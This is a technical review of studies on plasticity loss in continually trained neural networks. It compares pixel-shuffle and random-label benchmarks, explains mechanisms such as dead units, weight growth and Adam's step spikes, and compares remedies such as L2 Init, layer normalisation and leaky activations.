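Multiplying by $10^5$ makes the targets practically unrelated, even for similar inputs. The offset $a$ equals the trained network's mean prediction, because a target centred on zero would favour fresh networks, whose predictions start near zero. Each probe lasts 2,000 updates, and the results are averages over ten random functions.

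They used these probes on small reinforcement learning problems built from MNIST and CIFAR-10. An agent sees an image, chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward for the right one. Its training targets depend partly on an older copy of its own network, so they change whenever training updates that copy. The rewarded action matches the image's class in one version and a random label in another.

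On the probes, networks from later in training learned more slowly but did not settle at a higher loss. A cut-off of 2,000 updates matters because a slow network might reach the same loss with more time. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest convolutional network that fitted on one GPU lost some.

### The optimiser after a task change

A simpler experiment by Lyle and colleagues shows that the optimiser, Adam, can cause a collapse on its own. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then drew new labels for the same images. With Adam's usual settings, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU units died, although a newly initialised network could learn the same labels perfectly.

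Adam divides a running average of recent gradients, $m$, by the square root of a running average of their squares, $v$. With the usual settings, $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and $v$ keeps 99.9%. Gradients are tiny once the network has memorised its labels, and they jump when the labels change. If the new gradient has a constant size $G$ and the old ones are negligible, the step after $k$ updates is

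$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}=\alpha\,\frac{1-0.9^k}{\sqrt{1-0.999^k}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A steady gradient would give a step of $\alpha$. After the switch, the first step is already 3.2 times as large, the twelfth is 6.6 times as large, and the hundredth is still 3.2 times as large.

Lyle and colleagues avoided the collapse by keeping only 90% of the old value of $v$ at each update and adding a constant of 0.001 under the square root. With equal decay rates, the expression above never exceeds $\alpha$. The collapse therefore came from a mismatch between Adam's settings and sudden changes, and is weak evidence about whether memorising random labels had used up the network's capacity.

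### Tests of the proposed causes

Earlier work had proposed that large weights, low-rank features, low-rank weight matrices and dead units cause plasticity loss. To test these explanations, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on their small problems with different images, rewards, optimisers and random seeds. They reasoned that a real cause should correlate consistently with plasticity across all these conditions.

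None of the four measures correlated with plasticity loss in the same direction in every setting. Larger weights went with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but with slightly less on MNIST. The direction of the correlation also depended on the images for the rank of the weight matrices, and on the reward for feature rank and inactive units. Most of the correlations were weak.

The tests rule out each quantity as a complete explanation of plasticity loss, but not as a contributing cause. A contributing cause's correlation with plasticity loss can change sign if another kind of damage hides its effect. The same group later found an example in networks whose units have mostly died. Dead units block gradients, so the weights stop growing, and the network can have smaller weights than a healthy one and still be unable to learn.

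*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* gives a more general reason to distrust such measures. It constructs a network and a task on which the network cannot make any progress, even though several measures of its internal structure look favourable. These measures ignore the new task's labels, but whether a network can learn depends partly on which outputs it has to change.

Lyle and colleagues found more support for changes in the loss surface (the loss as a function of the weights). They compared gradient descent with a random walk that took steps of the same size from the same starting weights. Sharpness, the loss surface's greatest curvature, grew in both cases, but much faster under gradient descent. Training also made the gradients of some examples oppose one another, so reducing the loss on one raised it on another. Moving away from the starting weights did not have this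 effect on its own.

### From the task switch to dead and linear units

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked networks through the first updates after a relabelling. They trained a small network until it had memorised random labels for MNIST, then drew new labels and continued training from the same weights and optimiser state.

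The damage starts when the labels change and the network's confident predictions become wrong. Suppose the network gives 99.91% probability to each memorised label and 0.01% to each of the other nine. For an image whose label changes, the loss becomes $-\ln(0.0001)\approx9.2$. About 10% of images keep their label by chance, so the average loss is 8.3, compared with 2.3 for a network that guesses evenly. When an image's label changes, the error at the outputs, which backpropagation carries into the hidden layers, becomes about 1,500 times as large as just before the switch. That is only about 1.5 times the error in a network that guesses evenly, so larger weights and an optimiser adjusted to tiny gradients cause much of the danger.

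Training then goes through an "erasing" phase, in which the network becomes less confident before it learns the new labels. The reason is that random new labels pull in all directions, and only their average has a consistent effect across images. Averaged over the ten possible new labels, the error for output $k$ is $p_k-\tfrac1{10}$, which pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities. If $v_{ki}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $k$ and the network is almost certain of the old label, the signal reaching an active unit is

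$$\sum_k\Big(p_k-\tfrac{1}{10}\Big)v_{ki}\approx v_{\text{old},i}-\bar v_i$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the unit's average output weight. A unit with a weight of 2 to the old label and 0 to the others receives a signal of 1.8. A positive signal makes gradient descent lower the unit's activity.

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* explains why most signals have this sign. Memorising labels strengthens the connections from active units to the labels they support, so these connections tend to be above average. In the paper's simplified model, this pushes ReLU units downward after every switch. For four of the five activation functions tested, the model predicted the direction of the push for 90 to 100% of units, but accounted for only 13 to 60% of its size.

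When a training step on image $x_n$ lowers a first-layer unit's weighted sum, it also changes the sum for any other image $x_m$, in proportion to $x_n\cdot x_m+1$, where the 1 comes from the unit's bias. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this factor is positive for every pair of images, so the step lowers the sum for all of them. Lyle and colleagues saw updates that moved a unit's sum in the same direction for all the training images.

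A ReLU unit can die within a few large steps of this kind. Resetting Adam's running averages at the switch roughly halved the number of dead units, so outdated averages were only part of the cause. As the network learned the new labels, gradients from different images became more diverse and some units recovered.

A dead first-layer unit is even less likely to recover under random relabelling than under pixel shuffles, because its inputs never change. Dead units in later layers can recover if training the earlier layers changes the inputs they receive.

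Other units become linear. A ReLU unit whose sum is positive for every image outputs that sum unchanged. A leaky ReLU unit, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope such as 0.01, is linear if all its sums have the same sign. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units". Gradients still pass through them, so counting dead units does not reveal the problem. But a network made only of linear units computes a linear function of its input, however many layers it has. For MNIST, small weight changes can then alter each output in at most 784 independent ways, far too few to set the answers to 5,000 images separately.

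The weights also grow. Lyle and colleagues trained several architectures on new random labels for CIFAR-10 for 15 million updates, and in all of them the weights grew as plasticity declined. Larger weights tended to make the loss surface sharper, so an ordinary step could overshoot. The weights also grew at different rates in different layers, so no single learning rate suited every layer.

These forms of damage affected $K(x,x')$ similarly, which measures how much the answers to two inputs depend on the same weights. Its values for pairs of different images grew relative to its values for an image paired with itself, and they fell into a few simple patterns. Changing one answer then changes many others in the same way. This can help when a whole class gets a new name, but it is harmful when every image needs its own label.

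### Relabelling 1% to 100% of the images

Lyle and colleagues tested whether sudden changes matter by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and replacing a share of the labels at each switch. The share was fixed for each network and ranged from 1% to 100% across networks. Smaller changes came more often, so every network had the same total amount of relabelling over 4 million updates.

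The table also lists the accuracy and average loss just after a switch, calculated for a network that has memorised its labels with the confidence assumed above.

| Labels replaced | Updates between switches | Accuracy just after | Loss just after | Effect on later learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99.1% | 0.08 | Minimal |
| 10% | 10,000 | 91% | 0.8 | Rapid decline |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% | 8.3 | Steepest decline |

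Lyle and colleagues compared ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Performance fell more steeply when they changed more labels. When they replaced 10% of the labels, performance fell slightly more smoothly with leaky ReLU, but the trend was otherwise similar. Leaky ReLU units always pass some gradient, so dead units cannot be the only cause of the decline.

The experiment shows that the total amount of relabelling does not determine the damage. It is less clear how well the networks in the 1% condition could still learn, because they could score 99.1% after a switch without learning any of the new labels. A stricter comparison would give each network, from every condition, a completely new set of labels.

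### Layer normalisation with weight decay

The causes are partly independent, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place. Lyle and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer of protection has holes that another can cover. They prefer to combine layer normalisation with weight decay, which in this work means L2 regularisation.

Layer normalisation keeps the units' sums in a stable range, which reduces the number that die or become linear. It does not stop the weights from growing. In networks with normalisation layers, performance still declined steadily as the weights grew. Doubling the weights before such a layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient, so learning slows. Weight decay limits how much the weights grow.

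The same reasoning may explain why weight decay alone did not improve plasticity in the 2023 experiments, although layer normalisation did. If the units of an ordinary network die early, controlling the size of its weights comes too late to preserve plasticity.

Lyle and colleagues tested the combination on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet-18. Over 20 tasks, accuracy tended to improve. In a longer test with 200 relabellings and 40 million updates, fully connected networks still finished with nearly 100% accuracy. Convolutional networks needed a penalty ten times weaker to come close to the accuracy of networks without a penalty. Memorising arbitrary labels seems to require fairly large weights, so a penalty strong enough to protect later tasks can slow learning on the current one.

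Other remedies did less well. Resetting dead units helped but sometimes slowed learning within a task. Fixing the size of the weights at its initial value also slowed training. Penalties intended to improve the loss surface gave no consistent gain when added to normalisation.

### Newer theories of lasting damage

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* tests the push on hidden units by blocking it. In a ReLU network on randomly relabelled CIFAR-10, subtracting the mean from the input pixels alone left accuracy at 11% over tasks 31 to 50, while also subtracting the means of the hidden units' outputs raised it to 99%. Over 200 tasks, however, the push still reached the units through their biases, so accuracy over the last 20 tasks was 63%, compared with 99% when the biases were also restrained.

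The paper also reports an experiment that changed only the slopes through which gradients pass, without changing the network's predictions at that moment. Giving a degraded network its earlier slopes raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, depending on the setting, and giving a healthy network degraded slopes lowered it by 6 to 68 points. Accuracy changed in the same direction in all ten runs of each comparison. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the loss and all the weights were identical at the start of each comparison.

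Kastner and colleagues locate the damage in the weight matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is its condition number. On randomly relabelled CIFAR-10, the condition number grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the output layer. Backpropagation multiplies error signals by the same factors, so if a matrix has singular values of 3 and 0.01, a signal in the weak direction reaches the earlier layers 300 times smaller than an equal signal in the strong direction. A new task may need directions that training on the old tasks left weak.

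For a two-layer linear network, they prove that the time to learn a task that needs the weakest directions grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the condition number. Exponential growth in the condition number then lengthens learning only linearly over time, a fairly modest slowdown. Their remedy limits all singular values to between ½ and 2 after each task. It outperformed the six alternatives they tested on both random-label and other benchmarks.

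*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* looks at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss surface. In its linearised model, the error splits into independent directions, and after $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ the error in each has shrunk by a factor of

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 30,000 steps, an error shrinks to a thousandth if $\lambda$ is at least 0.23, but 74% of it remains if $\lambda$ is 0.01. The paper found that networks start new tasks with fewer and fewer usable directions, and that their accuracy falls at the same time.

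Its experiments do not include random relabelling, but the model helps explain why random labels are so hard to learn. Suppose that, for 1,200 images, only ten usable directions remain, one per class. If the network gives every image in a class the same answer, swapping the class names produces an error that lies entirely within those ten directions, so the network can correct it. Random labels spread the error over all 1,200 directions, and on average only $10/1200$, or 0.8%, of its squared size lies in the usable ones. A network could therefore fail completely on random labels and still adapt well to new class names.

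Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, ask why gradient descent does not repair the damage. They prove that gradient descent cannot leave certain sets of weights once it has entered them. In one kind of set, some units are saturated for every input and so receive no gradient. In the other, some units are duplicates with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Duplicate units produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical whatever the labels are.

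They confirmed this by widening trained networks with exact copies of their units. The copies stayed identical under both ordinary gradient descent and Adam. Dropout made them differ, and in fully connected networks, a single step with noise 1% the size of the gradient did too. Exact duplicates are therefore easy to separate, and the theorem does not show that the damage in ordinary networks is permanent. On 40 tasks made from photographs, dead or duplicate units did become more common as training accuracy fell.

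Joudaki and colleagues also argue that successful learning leads networks towards these traps. Networks that train for a long time develop nearly identical features for all images of the same class. This often helps them generalise on a fixed dataset, but leaves them with less varied features for learning a new task.

### Noise as a model of changing labels

The main defence of random relabelling is that nobody knows what a network will have to learn next. Lyle and colleagues chose random targets as a "uniform prior" over future changes, and argued that this captures a more universal form of plasticity. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* uses random labels to test a network's capacity to fit arbitrary data, so a low score points to a problem with fitting alone.

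But in practice, labels rarely change this way. For the news reader who buys a home, a whole group of articles becomes irrelevant at once, and a few examples are enough to show the pattern. A network cannot learn random labels this way. A uniform prior also gives almost all its weight to changes that have no pattern, so it is a poor estimate of the changes a deployed network will encounter.

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* makes it possible to judge part of this objection with numbers. It splits the push on a hidden unit at a task switch into two terms:

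$$S_{\text{real}}=S_{\text{rand}}-L$$

The first depends only on how often each new label occurs, and the second, $L$, on which images receive it. With random labels, $L$ is zero on average. In a convolutional network that learned real classes from CIFAR-100, $L$ was 7 to 12% as large as $S_{\text{rand}}$ in the last hidden layer. The typical figure was 48% early in a sequence of two-class photograph tasks. Random labels can therefore reproduce much of the pressure that a switch to real labels puts on hidden units.

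The remedies carried over less well to real labels. Centring the units and restraining their biases preserved accuracy over 200 random labellings, but in a fully connected network on real CIFAR-100 classes, the same treatment lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points from the third task onwards. In a network with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, limiting weight growth raised accuracy from 10% to 86% with random labels but lowered it by 2 points with real labels. The real-label tasks also introduce new images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label structure.

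Lyle and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because their standard set-up gives class relabelling and random relabelling the same 75,000 updates per task. Wider networks did better on both benchmarks, but deeper networks did better only with class relabelling, up to 12 layers. With random labels, deeper networks struggled even on the first task and then lost plasticity faster, although Lyle and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for four layers and better settings might have helped. A developer who used random labels to choose a network's depth could therefore reject the depth that adapts best when images of the same class still share a label.

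## The same remedies tested on both kinds of shift

Most remedies that preserve plasticity under one kind of shift also do so under the other, and some of the exceptions disappear with a different optimiser or activation function. Elsayed and Mahmood's ranking of methods reversed between shuffled pixels and exchanged class names, which suggests that the type of shift decides which remedy works, but comparisons across more benchmarks give this idea less support. A developer choosing a remedy may therefore need to know more than whether the inputs or the labels will change.

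### Five benchmarks and seven remedies

Kumar and colleagues used five benchmarks. They classified Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet and 5+1 CIFAR as input shift, and Random Label MNIST and Random Label CIFAR as concept shift.

Continual ImageNet, from Dohare and colleagues, has 500 tasks. In each, the network learns to distinguish two new classes of photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. 5+1 CIFAR uses the classes of CIFAR-100 and alternates between hard tasks with five new classes and easy tasks with one. An easy task lasts as long as a hard one, but the network can solve it by giving every image the same answer. Only the hard tasks count towards the score.

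Kumar and colleagues used small networks because limited capacity makes loss of plasticity worse. The networks for MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units, and those for photographs had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 100 units. They trained every network with Adam. For each remedy, they picked the settings with the highest accuracy over the whole sequence in three runs, then repeated the experiment with ten new random seeds.

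Two of the seven remedies add a penalty to the training loss $L$:

$$\text{L2: } L+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad\qquad \text{L2 Init: } L+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\theta_0$ for their values before training, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. If the loss hardly depends on a weight, L2 regularisation pulls that weight to zero. L2 Init, which Kumar and colleagues proposed, pulls it back to its starting value, where a later task may be able to use it.

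The other remedies are shrink and perturb, layer normalisation, CReLU and two resetting methods, continual backpropagation and ReDo.

### Pulling weights towards zero or towards their starting values

Networks trained with Adam alone either lost plasticity or performed poorly on each of the five benchmarks. L2 Init kept accuracy high on all five, and the two resetting methods did about as well. L2 regularisation prevented plasticity loss on Permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet, but networks trained with it still lost a lot of plasticity on 5+1 CIFAR and both random-label benchmarks.

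Four of these five results for L2 fit a division by type of shift. The exception is the failure on 5+1 CIFAR, which is an input-shift benchmark. The results for CReLU match neither that division nor the pattern for L2. CReLU performed well on four of the benchmarks, including both with random labels, but lost plasticity completely on 5+1 CIFAR.

One possible reason for the difference between the two penalties is that a randomly initialised weight matrix has full rank, whereas pulling every weight to zero can reduce the rank. Networks with L2 did have a lower feature rank than networks with L2 Init. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version of L2 Init that draws a new random target $\phi$ at every step. Since the starting distribution has a mean of zero, its average penalty is

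$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert^2=\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

L2 regularisation plus noise also lost plasticity on Random Label MNIST and 5+1 CIFAR. The benefit of L2 Init therefore depends on returning to one fixed set of starting weights. Continual backpropagation and CReLU performed well with surprisingly large weights, so small weights alone do not explain good performance.

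When Kumar and colleagues replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), networks lost less plasticity overall, but L2 regularisation now failed on Permuted MNIST as well as on Random Label MNIST. CReLU also lost plasticity on Permuted MNIST. Layer normalisation, which had prevented only part of the loss with Adam, became the best method on 5+1 CIFAR. L2 Init still worked wherever plasticity loss occurred. A claim that L2 regularisation suits input shift would therefore hold only for Adam.

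L2 with Adam might have done better on both random-label benchmarks if the penalty had been stronger, because the best penalty was the strongest one tested.

Preserving plasticity did not prevent forgetting. In a separate test with 20 pixel shuffles, networks with L2 Init averaged 81.1% online accuracy, but their test accuracy on earlier shuffles fell by an average of 63.4 points by the end of the sequence. With EWC instead, the fall was 39.0 points, but online accuracy was only 75.8%. With both penalties, the fall was 51.1 points and online accuracy was 80.0%. Kumar and colleagues did not tune the penalties for this test, so other settings may give both higher online accuracy and less forgetting.

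### What else differs between the benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in much more than the type of shift:

| Benchmark | Group | Images per task | Passes | Updates per task | Tasks | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Input shift | 10,000 | 1 | 625 | 500 | 312,500 |
| Continual ImageNet | Input shift | 1,200 | 10 | 120 | 500 | 60,000 |
| 5+1 CIFAR | Input shift | 2,500 (hard), 500 (easy) | 10 (hard), 50 (easy) | 780 | 30 | 23,400 |
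| Random Label MNIST, Random Label CIFAR | Concept shift | 1,200 | 400 | 30,000 | 50 | 1,500,000 |

A random-label task has 48 times as many updates as a Permuted MNIST task. Permuted MNIST also requires quick generalisation, while random-label tasks require fast memorisation. Later studies have kept these differences. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, for example, uses the same 30,000 updates per random-label task.

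Training length changes what a penalty does. With SGD, Kumar and colleagues settled on a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 0.01 for both penalties on both MNIST benchmarks. If a weight has no effect on the loss, each update multiplies its distance from the penalty's target by

$$1-2\alpha\lambda=0.9998$$

After the 625 updates of a pixel shuffle, 88% of the distance remains, compared with 0.25% after the 30,000 updates of a random-label task. The same setting therefore barely moves unused weights during the first task but resets them almost completely during the second.

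However, training length cannot explain all the failures of L2, since 5+1 CIFAR has the fewest updates. Its easy tasks may explain more, because a network that has given the same answer to every image for hundreds of updates starts the next hard task confidently wrong about all the images, much as it does after a relabelling. On shuffled digits, by contrast, Farquhar and Gal found that networks become uncertain after the switch.

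Continual ImageNet and 5+1 CIFAR both introduce new classes with every task, so neither is a pure input shift. The network for Continual ImageNet has only two outputs, so each output comes to stand for an unrelated class when the task changes, although no image ever receives two different labels. In 5+1 CIFAR, each class has its own output, but label frequencies change drastically between tasks.

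### Pixel shuffles and random labels with equal training

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) removed most of these differences for MNIST in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. Both of their versions use 51,200 images, 200 passes and 40,000 updates per task, and both train a network with three hidden layers of 256 units using Adam. One version changes the positions of the pixels, and the other gives every image a new random label.

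Their score is the error on all of a task's training images when the task ends. They avoid average online error because it can rise even when a network learns every task equally well by the end. This happened in one of their tests, where each new task began with a larger error than the one before. Some of the decline that Kumar and colleagues measured could therefore come from higher error at the start of each task.

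Networks lost plasticity on both versions. L2 Init prevented the loss on both, and so did a new penalty that compares the overall distribution of a layer's weights with its starting distribution. It sorts the current and the starting weights by size before subtracting them:

$$\sum_i\big(\theta_{(i)}-\theta_{0,(i)}\big)^2$$

In this formula, $\theta_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest weight in the layer. Suppose three weights start at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and end at 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The L2 Init penalty is $\lambda(0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2)=0.06\lambda$, but the sorted penalty is zero because the final weights are the same three values in a different order.

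The two penalties reached similar errors on both MNIST versions. In principle, the sorted penalty should suit pixel shuffles especially well, since a network can solve a new shuffle by reordering its first-layer weights, which the sorted penalty does not penalize. The sorted penalty did better on CIFAR-10 with random labels and on Continual ImageNet, which have different kinds of shift.

Even with equal training, the two MNIST versions differ in difficulty. The shuffled digits keep their true labels, which follow a rule that a network can learn. With random labels, the network has to store $51{,}200\times\log_2 10\approx170{,}000$ bits in about 334,000 weights.

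Lewandowski and colleagues also varied the training length while keeping random labels. With 25 passes per task, networks lost plasticity before they had overfitted the first few tasks. With 400 passes, they still lost plasticity eventually, but the error levelled off at a lower value than with 25 passes. Plasticity loss under random relabelling therefore does not require long training.

### Directions of curvature

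Lewandowski and colleagues wanted an explanation that held for both kinds of shift. They first looked for counterexamples to four existing explanations, using just 1,280 randomly labeled MNIST images and changing only the activation function.

| Proposed cause | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Weight updates shrink | With leaky ReLU, updates grew while the error rose |
| Feature rank falls | With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, rank fell while the error stayed low |
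| Units become inactive | With leaky ReLU, the error rose without more inactivity |
| Weights grow | With ReLU, weights stopped growing while the error rose, and in a linear network they kept growing while the error stayed low |

Raising the feature rank with a penalty did not help either. In a leaky ReLU network, both the rank and the error increased between tasks 5 and 10.

The linear network could fit these tasks because it can represent 7,840 independent input-output weights, far more than the 1,280 images require. On all 51,200 images, its error stayed high but constant. It had not lost plasticity, since it could never have fitted those labels.

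Their own explanation is that networks lose directions in which the loss surface curves. They measure this at the start of each task by the effective rank of the Hessian, meaning the number of its largest singular values needed to make up 99% of their total. The full matrix is too large to compute for most networks, so they approximate it with the gradients $g_i$ of the loss on individual images:

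$$H\approx\sum_i g_ig_i^\top$$

The rank of this sum equals the rank of a much smaller table of the products $g_i\cdot g_j$ for every pair of images. If most images change the weights in similar directions, the table has a low rank, and the network has few independent ways of changing its answers. This is close to Lyle and colleagues' observation that changing one answer in a degraded network also changes many others.

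The number of directions fell when plasticity fell, on both pixel shuffles and random labels, and stayed fairly constant when a penalty preserved plasticity. It also fell in a longer run in which a tanh network eventually lost plasticity, while the feature rank stayed constant. The measure is therefore more consistent than the four it replaces. It does not show what starts the loss of plasticity, and Lewandowski and colleagues say they do not know why networks lose these directions. The approximation also became less accurate in later tasks, after much of the plasticity had already been lost.

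### Dropout and trainability

*Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested remedies separately for input trainability and label trainability, terms adapted from the reinforcement learning study PLASTIC. Input trainability is the ability to fit new inputs, and label trainability is the ability to fit new relationships between inputs and labels. Both tests used networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units and measured accuracy on the training data. The optimizers, Adam and SGD, and the learning rates were also the same in both tests.

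The training schedules still differed. The input test had 800 pixel shuffles, again with one pass through 60,000 images for each (118 updates). The label test had 200 random labellings, with 100 passes through 1,600 images for each (2,500 updates).

Ordinary networks lost accuracy in both tests with both optimisers, and dropout failed to prevent this in most conditions. Park and colleagues suggest that dropout trains many smaller networks within the full one, and that each of them loses plasticity. To check this, they took random subnetworks from a network trained on random labels and trained them on new tasks. The subnetworks learned less well when the full network had been trained with more dropout.

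In their alternative, a unit outputs only the positive part of its sum with probability $p$, as ReLU does, and otherwise outputs only the negative part. The best $p$ was 0.99 in most conditions. At that setting, a unit whose sum is negative for every image still receives a gradient 1% of the time, so it can recover. This method kept accuracy high in both tests with both optimisers. DropReLU, an older method that randomly switches units between ReLU and a linear function, did too.

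In another random-label experiment, the typical sum in a late hidden layer drifted to nearly −2,500 by task 30 with dropout, but stayed much closer to zero with the new method. The sum shifted considerably in the early tasks with both methods, so an early shift alone does not necessarily cause plasticity loss.

Other remedies were less reliable. L2 Init and shrink and perturb often struggled at low learning rates, even though L2 Init had been the most consistent method for Kumar and colleagues. This version of shrink and perturb moves every weight a fraction of the way back to its starting value, and the best fraction differed between the tests. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was 0.2 for pixel shuffles and 0.8 for random labels. With SGD at the higher of its two learning rates, it was 0.1 for pixel shuffles and 0.2 for random labels. More of what a network learns may be worth keeping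 from one shuffle to the next than from one random labelling to the next, but the optimiser and the unequal schedules may also have affected these values.

Dropout's results depended more on whether a test measured fitting or generalisation than on the type of shift. It failed both trainability tests, but it performed well on unseen photographs when the training data arrived in ten portions and earlier portions were no longer available. It also raised test accuracy by 10.9 points in a network that had first trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100, and by 10.1 points in a fresh network. The gain therefore reflects better generalisation overall and is little evidence that dropout preserves plasticity.

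### Seventeen activation functions

In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney compared 17 activation functions on the five benchmarks of Kumar and colleagues, so their results show how well the ranking on one benchmark predicts the ranking on another. The table gives the rank correlations between benchmarks, calculated from the average online accuracies they reported. A value of 1 means the functions rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

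| | Continual ImageNet | 5+1 CIFAR | Random Label MNIST | Random Label CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Continual ImageNet | | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 5+1 CIFAR | | | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Random Label MNIST | | | | 0.87 |

The correlation between two benchmarks averages 0.79 when they are in the same group and 0.67 when they are in different groups. The type of shift seems to matter somewhat, but the ranking of remedies is mostly the same for both types. Continual ImageNet correlates more strongly with Random Label CIFAR than with 5+1 CIFAR, even though Continual ImageNet and 5+1 CIFAR are both in the input-shift group.

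Lillo and Cheney designed a leaky ReLU with a randomly varying slope and a smooth bend at zero. It came first on four benchmarks and second on 5+1 CIFAR, with other leaky functions close behind. For ordinary leaky ReLU, the best slope for negative sums was 0.6 on Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet and Random Label CIFAR. The benchmarks differ much more in how far a poor choice of function lowers accuracy than in which functions work best. The gap between the best and worst functions was 14 points on Permuted MNIST and 73 points on each random-label benchmark. ReLU scored 79% on Permuted MNIST and 20% on Random Label MNIST.

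CELU, which bends smoothly towards a fixed negative value, was one of the exceptions. It ranked seventh on Permuted MNIST and third on 5+1 CIFAR, but near the bottom on both random-label benchmarks. Lillo and Cheney also tuned the functions unequally, trying 175 configurations of their own smooth leaky function, 64 of leaky ReLU and two of ReLU on each benchmark. This favours the adjustable functions. Several of the 17 functions are also closely related, which raises the correlations.

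Lillo and Cheney then added L2 Init, EWC or self-normalised resets, which reset a unit when it has been inactive for unusually long compared with its own past. The scores below seem to be final accuracies, because some are exactly 100% on random labels. An average over a whole task could not be that high, since accuracy starts near 10% after every relabelling. The scores are therefore comparable only with one another.

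| Activation and benchmark | L2 Init | Self-normalised resets | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Permuted MNIST | 93.4% | 85.7% | 53.9% |
| ReLU, Random Label MNIST | 100.0% | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| ReLU, Random Label CIFAR | 93.7% | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Leaky ReLU, Permuted MNIST | 91.6% | 89.4% | 58.4% |
| Leaky ReLU, Random Label MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| Leaky ReLU, Random Label CIFAR | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

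The reset method fails on concept shift in ReLU networks, but with leaky ReLU it reaches 100% on both random-label benchmarks. Someone who tested only ReLU networks could therefore conclude that resets work for input shift but not for concept shift. The failure may also be specific to this reset method, since continual backpropagation and ReDo worked on random labels in Kumar and colleagues' ReLU networks.

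The difference in measures also casts doubt on one of Lillo and Cheney's conclusions. They report that L2 Init reduced accuracy on 5+1 CIFAR from 72.3% to 20.4% in networks with Deep Fourier features, which use sines and cosines as activations. They suggest this happened because a good solution lies too far from the starting weights. But the 72.3% is an average over training, and they also report that the same network's final test accuracy without L2 Init was 51.2 points lower, or about 21%. If the 20.4% is also a final test accuracy, L2 Init made almost no difference to it.

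That 51-point gap is one sign that a high score on 5+1 CIFAR depends heavily on memorising, as it does with random labels. With most of the leaky functions, final test accuracy on 5+1 CIFAR was also 17 to 30 points below average training accuracy. On Permuted MNIST, it was higher than the training average for all 17 functions, and on Continual ImageNet the two were within about 6 points of each other for every function except Deep Fourier. In the Adam experiments of Kumar and colleagues, L2 failed only on 5+1 CIFAR and the two random-label benchmarks. The need to memorise therefore matches L2's failures better than the type of shift does, although it does not explain why L2 also failed on Permuted MNIST with SGD.

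### Which results carry over

The table compares results for pixel shuffles and random labels only, since the other two input-shift benchmarks also bring new classes.

| Remedy and study | Pixel shuffles | Random labels | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 with Adam (Kumar and colleagues) | Worked | Failed | No |
| L2 with SGD (Kumar and colleagues) | Failed | Failed on MNIST | Yes, for MNIST |
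| L2 Init with Adam (Kumar and colleagues) | Worked | Worked | Yes |
| L2 Init and the sorted penalty (Lewandowski and colleagues) | Worked | Worked | Yes |
| Dropout (Park and colleagues) | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Yes |
| Interval-wise dropout, DropReLU (Park and colleagues) | Worked | Worked | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU with a tuned slope (Lillo and Cheney) | Near the top | In the top half | Yes |
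| Self-normalised resets with ReLU (Lillo and Cheney) | Worked | Failed | No |
| Self-normalised resets with leaky ReLU (Lillo and Cheney) | Worked | Worked | Yes |

The reversal that Elsayed and Mahmood found is compatible with this pattern. It concerned methods that protect old weights, and those weights are much less worth protecting when labels are random than when class names are exchanged.

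### Separating the type of shift from memorisation

An experiment with four conditions could distinguish between the two explanations for L2's failures. All four would use the same 1,200 MNIST images, network and number of updates.

| | Labels follow the digits | Labels are random |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | Shuffle the pixels and keep the true labels | Give each image one random label at the start, then shuffle the pixels for each task |
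| Labels change | Exchange the class names for each task | Give each image a new random label for each task |

A fully connected network makes this comparison unusually clean. For a newly initialized one, every pixel order is equally hard to learn on average, and so is every order of the class names. Any difference between the two conditions in each column therefore comes from training on earlier tasks.

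The experiment would compare the advantage of L2 Init over L2 across conditions. This advantage should differ mainly between the rows if the type of shift decides whether L2 works, and mainly between the columns if memorisation does. Running the experiment with both Adam and SGD would show whether either pattern holds for both optimisers.

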